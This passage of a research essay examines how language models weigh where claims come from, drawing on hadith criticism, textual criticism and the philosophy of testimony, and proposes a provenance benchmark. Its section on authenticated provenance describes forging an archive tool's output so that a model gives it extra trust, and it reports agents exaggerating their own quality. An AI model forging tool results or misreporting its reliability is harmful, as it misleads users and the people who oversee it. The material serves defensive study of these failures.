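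The content check caused most of the problems. It compared words and looked for negations, and it could not decide on most real sentences, so claims with good chains went to review instead of to readers. The experiment also assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and the amount of review limited how many claims got through. That assumption may partly explain why the 4.8% was clean. When Raja made it harder for a transmitter to lose its grade, ISNAD served up to 10% of claims, but the audits then recovered at most one of the four grades.

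The simpler system was also a weak comparison. It served the claims with the highest confidence scores, but a formula had assigned those scores before the corruption, so they could not reflect it. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked real models how confident they were. Across four families of open models, confidence tended to be higher for invented answers than for correct ones. It separated the two with a score of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, and was highest for plausible inventions, such as details of a syndrome with a made-up name. Reversing a score so far below chance could make it useful, but would be risky with other kinds of question. A model's own confidence is therefore a poor choice for a provenance record.

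Raja tested corroboration separately, on matching sentences from two physics textbooks by different authors and publishers. In all 104 cases, the second chain raised the grade of the first. Raja had deliberately labelled the first chain weak, so the result shows that the rule applies when it should, but doesn't show that the upgraded claims were more often true. In a similar test on Wikipedia articles, the system correctly gave no upgrade in all eight control cases, including one where both chains used models from the same family.

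### Scoring claims and transmitters together

ISNAD needs audits to identify reliable transmitters. In *Crowdsourced Information Authentication*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghriss (2025) proposes learning which transmitters are reliable from the claims themselves. The method starts with a rough estimate of each transmitter's reliability and repeats four steps.

1. Score each chain by its least reliable transmitter.
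2. Rank the chains that carry the same claim from best to worst, and reduce the score of any chain that overlaps with a better one. If two chains share a third of their handovers, the lower one loses a third of its score.
3. Add up the scores and multiply by a content score, which experts set to 0 for an impossible claim. If the total is *S*, the claim's authenticity is *S* / (*S* + *α*), where *α* is a constant that keeps the result below 1.
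4. Give each transmitter a new reliability, which is roughly the average authenticity of the claims they passed on. A second constant, *δ*, lowers the figure, especially for people with few claims.

In Ghriss's example, Ali has a reliability of 0.9, Bob 0.6 and Carol 0.5. Ali passes a saying to both Bob and Carol, so the chain through Bob scores 0.6 and the one through Carol 0.5. The chains share one of three handovers, which reduces the second score by a third, to 0.33. The total is 0.93, and with *α* at 0.5 the authenticity is 0.93 / 1.43, or 0.65. Carol also passes on a report that the Prophet used a compass for prayer, and this report has a content score of 0. After many rounds with *δ* at 1, Carol's reliability falls to 0.10, and Ali's and Bob's to 0.21.

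It makes sense that Carol ends up last, but these numbers are not probabilities. Bob passed on nothing false and still lost two-thirds of his reliability. With both constants at 0.1, he would have risen to 0.81 after the first round, ahead of Ali at 0.58 and Carol at 0.42.

Ghriss shows that at least one stable set of scores exists, but not that the repeated updates always reach one. They are sure to do so if the two constants are large enough, but that condition also allows only one stable result. Zero for everyone is a stable result, because if every reliability is zero, every chain scores zero and so do all the new reliabilities. The scores would therefore shrink to zero unless somebody fixed the reliability of every transmitter in at least one chain beforehand.

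### Who wrote the record?

Both methods assume that the list of transmitters is genuine. A web page or a faulty agent can misreport where its information came from, as hadith forgers did.

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is a text's own statement of its origin, such as "according to the town archive". Role-based provenance is a message's position in the conversation format, which separates user messages from tool results. Authenticated provenance is an origin established by a check outside the text.

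In arithmetic tests, nine open models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came as a tool's result than when a user stated it. They were also more likely to accept it when the user attributed it to a calculator ("my calculator showed") than when the user gave it as a belief ("I believe the answer is"), typically by about 18 percentage points. The tool's name made little difference.

A tool's message also made the models give less weight to what they already knew. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a message roughly as

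final log-odds = *w* × initial log-odds + push from the message

Following the rules of probability would keep *w* at 1. In these models, *w* was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the answer came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 16 to 1 before the message arrives. With *w* at 0.5, those odds count as only 4 to 1, and with *w* at 0 they do not count at all.

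An attacker can exploit a model's extra trust in an archive by writing exactly what the archive's search tool would have returned. No rule that uses only the words can tell the forgery from a real result, so the forgery gets all of that extra trust. Reserving a position in the model's input for tool results gives little protection when the tool fetches web pages, because anyone can write a web page.

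Kawada and Kellis also give the limit on how well anyone can guess a text's origin when the imitation is imperfect. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − *D*)/2, where *D* measures how different the texts from the two origins are. *D* is 0 if the texts have the same distribution and 1 if the two origins never produce the same text. A perfect imitator makes *D* zero, so the best guess is wrong half the time.

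A tool can make forgeries of its output detectable by attaching a short code calculated from the output and a secret key. If the key is 128 bits long, an attacker who doesn't have it has at most one chance in 2^128 of producing the right code. A program outside the model and the conversation must check the code, because an attacker could also write a sentence saying that the code is valid.

Developers have begun to build such checks. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that signs a receipt for each tool call, with the tool's name, its inputs and a hash of its output, but has no function for signing a model's prose. *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages, 2026) routes an agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent cannot control, and the agent's messages carry the signed records behind each claim. A tool result reported without such a record is treated only as the agent's own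 claim. Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), these signatures let each company check its own output but do not yet let outsiders verify where it came from.

A signature also covers only the exact text that was signed. If a model restates a signed search result in its own words, the signature cannot show that the new sentence follows from the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, says that reliably tracing individual claims through the paraphrases, summaries and memories of a long agent run is an open problem.

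It is easier to test whether agents pass on the record itself. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts an agent's output as complete if it is in the right format, repeats the source and support status the agent received, and correctly lists and counts the transmitters. An agent could meet these criteria and still change the claim, so the researchers separately compare the claim's meaning with the original. They also score each stage separately, which can hide the total loss. If each of five agents independently kept 95% of the records intact, only about 77% of claims would arrive with a complete record.

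### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Even with a complete and authentic record, a model may notice a problem but not act on it. Kawada and Kellis found an extreme form of this in twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

They used logic puzzles in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. In one conversation, the model judged a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. In another, it had to solve the puzzle after a user or a tool supplied the same faulty proposal. The table gives results for five of the models.

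| Model | Faulty proposals it rejected when checking | Rejected proposals it then gave as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 100% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral (14B) | 99.5% | 93.0% |

The first column overstates the models' ability, because every proposal in that test was faulty and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Kawada and Kellis also asked about single conditions, some of which held. Eleven of the twelve models scored between 67% and 100% on these questions, where chance is 50%, so most of them could do at least part of the check.

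The checking prompt also let the model write out its reasoning, while the solving prompt allowed only an answer. A model that rejected a proposal when asked to check it may not have checked it when asked to solve the problem. Results on physics and molecular biology problems, where models could reason before answering, give some support to this explanation. Ten of the twelve models hardly used the opportunity, but Gemma 4 (31B) did. On circuits and gene sequences, it adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most. Newer models that reason at length by default may do better still.

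Lack of reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because some models had useful information and did not use it. In the sum 4 × 28 + 15 = 127, checking the last digit rules out a proposed answer of 138 but not 137. Kawada and Kellis could tell from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer passed this check, with an accuracy of 84% in Llama 3.1 (8B) and 75% in a small Gemma model. They then varied the strength of that signal. Across the range, Gemma's acceptance of the proposed answers rose from 37% to 53%, but Llama's barely changed, even though the signal was clearer in Llama.

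Asking the model afterwards what it thought of the evidence doesn't help much. Before answering 60 such problems, Llama called the proposed answer correct in 58. When the researchers altered its internal state so that it never used the proposed answer, it called all 60 incorrect, which shows that its stated opinion had followed its answer.

Developers who put a claim's history in the prompt rely on the model to act on it, which is the step that failed in these experiments. In a related failure, GPT-5.5 recognised that two reports of medical studies described the same trial but still counted both. It is safer to let a program outside the model decide how to treat the claim, as ISNAD does. The model that answers questions never sees a quarantined claim, although it could still produce the same claim from its weights.

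Such a program is only as good as its content check, and Raja considers a better one, perhaps based on a language model, the most valuable next step. Kawada and Kellis's results suggest asking a model to judge each claim in a separate conversation, with room to reason, and having the program enforce the verdict. When they asked models to judge a whole solution without room to reason, ten of the twelve were no better than chance at telling valid solutions from faulty ones. Developers would also have to test the checker on many true claims, because a checker that rejected everything would stop every error but leave the knowledge base with no claims to serve.

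## Whether the old methods carry over to language models

The case for borrowing from hadith critics, textual critics and oral historians is an argument with four premises.

1. Claims reach a model by steps that somebody can identify.
2. The transmitters at those steps have reliabilities stable enough to grade.
3. Investigators can detect when one report depends on another.
4. Knowing all this improves judgment beyond what checking the claim's content would achieve alone.

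Each premise is true of some claims and false of others.

### Is there a chain to recover?

When a model answers from its context, the steps are often recorded, or a developer could record them. Answers from the weights are harder to trace because training blends billions of documents into the same numbers. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a language model "severs that chain" and leaves readers with nothing real to assess about the source, so they have to judge the content. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the statistical patterns of human writing more consistently than the identity of its sources. In tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed to name its sources for web pages, which fits this prediction.

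Textual critics also deal with mixed sources, which they call contamination, but the parallel is only partial. A scribe who worked from two manuscripts usually took each word from one or the other, so an editor can try to trace each reading to its source. A model may date a bridge to 1931 without drawing on any document that gives the date, for example because a list of the county's other bridges makes 1931 a likely guess. The epic singers Albert Lord studied are a closer match, because they built songs from phrases that the whole region used. The comparison with contamination works best when a model reproduces something rare and specific, such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

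Developers have one great advantage over editors, because they can keep every training document, remove some and train again, while most of the manuscripts an editor needs have disappeared.

Sometimes knowing which stage of training a statement came from is enough to judge its value as evidence, without finding the particular source. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced what models say about their own minds and found that the stock denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used for fine-tuning. She treats such statements as evidence only if the words refer to the model itself and the state they describe helped to cause them. Models fail the first condition before fine-tuning. Afterward, their answers still depend on how the question is phrased and show no dependence on an internal state, so the denial is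 poor evidence about the model's mind.

If nobody can find even that much, a reader can treat a date from a model's weights as weak until another chain of transmission supports it, as hadith critics did with a report that had a missing link.

### Does a speaker need a record?

Grading transmitters makes most sense if a speaker's word needs outside support, as David Hume thought it did. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that people usually tell the truth, so our trust should vary with that experience. He was suspicious of testimony when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, or have an interest in what they say, all grounds that a hadith critic would recognize.

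Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764, in a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He held that people have two matching instincts, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age. But children, he said, believe everything until somebody deceives them, and without that trust they could learn nothing from a teacher. Philosophers call Hume's side reductionist and Reid's anti-reductionist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes the dispute as the dominant problem in the field.

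C.A.J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) takes a position close to Reid's. According to *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, Coady objects that Hume relies on humanity's collective experience of witnesses, which any one person knows about mainly from other witnesses. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* replies that Coady misreads Hume and that Hume's view is better than Coady's.

Coady also seems to argue that nobody could learn a language from reports that were mostly false. The reviewer answers with an imaginary case in which a computer feeds several brains the same illusion from birth. The brains could teach one another to speak even though their reports about the world were systematically false. The example suits language models well because they learn language from text. A model trained on a million pages that all gave the wrong years for bridges could still write good English, so its fluency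 is no evidence that its dates are right.

Reid's presumption of trust doesn't obviously extend to a model's answers. It rests on a speaker's instinct to tell the truth, which a model lacks, although people with that instinct wrote much of its training data. Hume's demand for a record therefore seems right here. Coady's objection has less force for models because a developer can test them directly on thousands of questions, but it still applies because the answer key comes from textbooks and other people's measurements.

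A model that reads documents is more like Reid's child, because it has to begin with some trust and adjust it. If it ignored every page without a track record, it would probably ignore the town record of the bridge's opening too.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Hadith critics graded transmitters on integrity as well as precision, and what integrity would mean for a model that may have no beliefs is unclear. Many philosophers have held that speakers can't pass on knowledge they lack. Carter and Nickel discuss the best-known counterexample, from Jennifer Lackey, in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith but accepts that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks her duty is to teach what the evidence supports, so she prepares careful notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from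 *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

Paul Faulkner replied that somebody earlier in the chain did know it, and that the knowledge passed through Stella. Carter and Nickel therefore constructed a chain in which nobody believes the claim. Three religious physicists expect an experiment to support their faith. One observes a particle that counts strongly against that faith and submits the result to a journal, and the other two repeat the experiment as referees and confirm the result. None of the three believes it, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her physics class. If her students now know that the particle exists, no earlier speaker had that knowledge to pass on. On Lackey's account, they learn because Stella's words are reliable.

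*Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) describes the reverse case, also Lackey's. Jill sees an orca and tells Phil. She knows what she saw, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have told him the same thing if she had seen nothing. Phil gains a true belief, but arguably not knowledge. Unlike Stella's words, Jill's don't depend on the evidence, and this difference seems to matter more than what either of them believes.

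Researchers can measure this kind of dependence in a model without deciding whether it believes anything, for instance by altering the dates in the passages it reads. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to it. If a model without access to tracking data tells a customer when a package will arrive, the claim is unjustified regardless of the model's internal states. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reserves assertion in the full sense for speakers who can cooperate in a conversation, but allows that language models may transmit knowledge in a different way.

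Robert Audi's objection to the original story is more troubling for models. He points out that Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, so her word alone is not a safe basis for belief. Carter and Nickel avoid this by letting her choose the material for an optional course. A model that answers 1913 to a neutral question but 1931 to a user who insists on 1931 is like Stella at a school that requires her to teach something false. For a model, integrity can therefore mean how well its answers resist pressure unrelated to the evidence, which testers can grade.

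### One model, many grades

A model's reliability varies with the subject, the prompt and the version, and people's reliability varies too. Graham and Bachman retell Fred Dretske's story of George, who can always recognize a Medoc, which is a type of Bordeaux, but thinks that Chianti also comes from Bordeaux. He can reliably tell whether a wine is a Medoc but not whether it is a Bordeaux, so a single rating of his reliability about wine would mislead anyone who relied on it.

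Estimating separate reliability grades takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer wants one for each combination of 50 subjects, 10 kinds of prompt and 4 versions of a model, which makes 2,000 grades. If the true reliability is about 90%, estimating each grade to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 checks, or 800,000 in all.

A developer can collect far more evidence about a model than a critic could about a dead transmitter, at least for questions with known answers, because a program can ask them automatically. A fixed version of a model also doesn't become less reliable in the way a human transmitter might after aging or losing his notebooks. Its grade should be stable as long as the version, the task and the kind of prompt stay the same, though it may not carry over when one of them changes. The web pages that the model reads are harder to grade, because nobody can test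 a source such as a newspaper by running it repeatedly.

Transmitters should not grade themselves. *Grading the Narrators* cites a 2026 result by Prakash that if AI agents can exaggerate their own quality, sending work to the highest-rated agents can turn out worse than choosing at random.

### Who gets the bad grades

Hume's essay also shows the danger of grading witnesses as a group, which leaves no individual able to change the grade. He counts it against miracles that reports of them abound among "ignorant and barbarous nations", and he calls the witnesses to Muhammad's miracles "a few barbarous Arabians". Sunni critics also graded the Companions as a group, but favorably, taking their integrity for granted.

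In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, a Black man in *To Kill a Mockingbird* whom a white jury convicts despite strong evidence of his innocence. She also pointed out that people may never be asked what they know if others distrust them.

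A grading system can produce the same silence without anyone intending it. Suppose it gives newspapers a starting score of 0.8 and private individuals 0.4, shows readers only claims from sources above 0.5, and checks only the claims it has shown. A private eyewitness who is right 95% of the time will stay at 0.4 because the system never checks her claims. If somebody checked 20 of them and found 19 correct, Huang, Liu and colleagues' formula for track records would give her a score of 0.91.

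The remedy for prejudice in the grades is to check a random sample of claims from every source, whatever its grade, against evidence that doesn't come only from the favored sources. *Grading the Narrators* asks whether it is fair to grade human contributors but doesn't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues found that models already prefer governments and newspapers to private individuals, so removing grades would not remove the prejudice, and an eyewitness would have no explicit grade to dispute.

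### Agreement that leaves no trace

Textual critics detect dependence through shared errors, a method that fails when the dependent reports happen to be true. Graham and Bachman give an example that Graham devised. The army of a small country plans to kill the president and orders every reporter, under threat, to report an assassination whatever happens. All but one give in. The plot succeeds, and the honest reporter, who is the only eyewitness, writes what he saw. The newspaper reports are all correct, so they share no error, and they may not have a sentence in common. But only the honest reporter's account is evidence, because the others would have printed the same story if the president had survived.

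Reid wrote that testimony can gain "an irresistible strength" from the number, character and disinterestedness of witnesses and from the "impossibility of collusion". Most of these are facts about the witnesses, so an investigator has to look beyond the reports for evidence of, for example, who owned a newspaper or threatened its reporters, and sometimes no such evidence survives.

The premise that investigators can detect dependence is false in general, but a weaker version is enough in practice. Investigators can detect some dependence, and can ask for positive evidence of independence before giving a second report full weight. Shao and colleagues' results support partly discounting the second report, rather than ignoring it, when honest witnesses can't prove they worked separately.

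### When the content is enough

Readers can check some claims without knowing where they came from. A proof-checking program such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The reader still has to trust the program and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. The source also doesn't matter for a sum, or for a puzzle solution that is easy to check.

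Provenance matters for testimony about events, data and persons. Nothing in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" shows whether the year is right. A statistician can repeat the analysis of a traffic survey on the bridge, but has to take somebody's word that the cars were actually counted. Anyone who wants to know what the mayor told the clerk in private has to rely on one of them.

Even for these claims, a reader should require stronger testimony when the claim is unlikely. But judging by content alone can also mislead. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and says he reasoned justly because he had experienced nothing like it. The prince was still wrong, and without seeing ice for himself he could learn the truth only from witnesses he had good reason to trust. A model whose training ended before a surprising event is in much the same position.

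Models don't always check content when weighing sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one scenario, a source supported its estimate of customer retention with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400 that should have given an interval nearly 4 points wide. When the models reviewed that claim on its own, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

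They rarely used this ability when they had to combine the sources into one estimate. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible figure 12% to 29% of the time, and often relied on the source anyway.

A checklist of the exact flaws to look for made some models trust the bad statistics less, but it usually made those models trust good ones less too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which slightly overstates the effect on Claude Opus 4.5, because its trust fell more for impossible statistics than for valid ones. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following this one, its reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. A real user would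 seldom know which flaws to list. Hadith critics' habit of judging the chain and the content separately seems a sensible precaution here, because otherwise the content of a source that looks rigorous may go unchecked.

Evidence that source ratings improve a model's answers is limited. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents as equally reliable. The paper also reports a preliminary experiment in which a model rated the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Such a small gain may be due to chance, and a model probably knows enough about popular misconceptions to judge many of the claims by their content. Provenance helped much more in Metales and colleagues' experiment with invented statements, which nobody could judge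 by their content.

### What a full test would contain

An adequate test needs documents whose history the testers know because they created it, like the manuscripts that researchers had volunteers copy by hand. They could invent a county and 400 claims about its events, its statistics and its residents. Each claim would have its own family of perhaps ten documents:

- One or two first-hand records, made independently. Some would be wrong, so that a model couldn't score well by always trusting the oldest document.
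- Copies, paraphrases and summaries, with errors planted at known steps. In some families, a copyist would mix two sources or accidentally restore the right answer.
- Labels naming each document's source, some of them forged, and a tool that can verify the genuine ones.
- Background evidence such as dates, owners and letters, which would sometimes reveal collusion.

In some families the testers would remove a crucial document, so that the correct answer would be "unknown". They would also balance the families so that the version found in the most documents would be right only half the time.

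The model would then answer the five questions about each claim, and each question would have its own score.

| Question | What the model must give | Tests that cover part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it first? | The earliest source of the claim, or "unknown" | CiteME, for one step back; Khalifa and colleagues, for facts in the weights |
| By what path did it come? | The family tree, including which document came first | The University of Helsinki's challenge, for tree-building programs |
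| How reliable was each step? | An error rate for each transmitter, and the step where the claim changed | Schuster and colleagues; Pradhan and Goley |
| How many independent reports are there? | The number of independent reports that the documents are worth | Shao and colleagues; Metales and colleagues |
| Is it true? | A probability | *ConflictScore*, without source reliability |

Several existing designs are worth reusing. Schuster and colleagues made the conflicting facts equally plausible, so that only their sources gave a reason to choose between them. The prompts in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) give a source's accuracy on earlier tasks, either 95% or 55%, and then its estimate. A full test would instead make the model work out the source's accuracy from the documents.

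When Pradhan and Goley asked six models for a statistical review, all six criticized every valid claim as well as every flawed one. A score that gives credit for any criticism of a flawed claim could therefore mislead. A model should get credit only for naming the particular fault, and should lose credit for finding faults in sound documents.

The test should also measure whether the model uses what it finds about which reports are independent, which GPT-5.5 failed to do with reports of medical trials. Testers could ask how many reports are independent in one conversation and how likely the claim is to be true in another. They could then change the background evidence so that a copy becomes an independent report, which should raise the probability the model gives the claim. A model that counts the independent reports correctly but doesn't change its probability would pass on independence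 and fail on truth.

With 400 families, the margin of error on each question would be about five percentage points. The testers could run everything twice, once with the documents in the model's context and once with the model trained on them instead, so that it would have to answer from its weights.

Existing tests cover reliability and independence best. The largest gaps are in tests that ask a language model to reconstruct a path of several steps, and in tests that give it forged labels and a way to check them. Success on artificial chains may not carry over to real ones, as with the programs for identifying hadith narrators. A model that did well would therefore still need to be tested on real claims whose history someone has already traced, preferably ones too obscure for it to have memorized.
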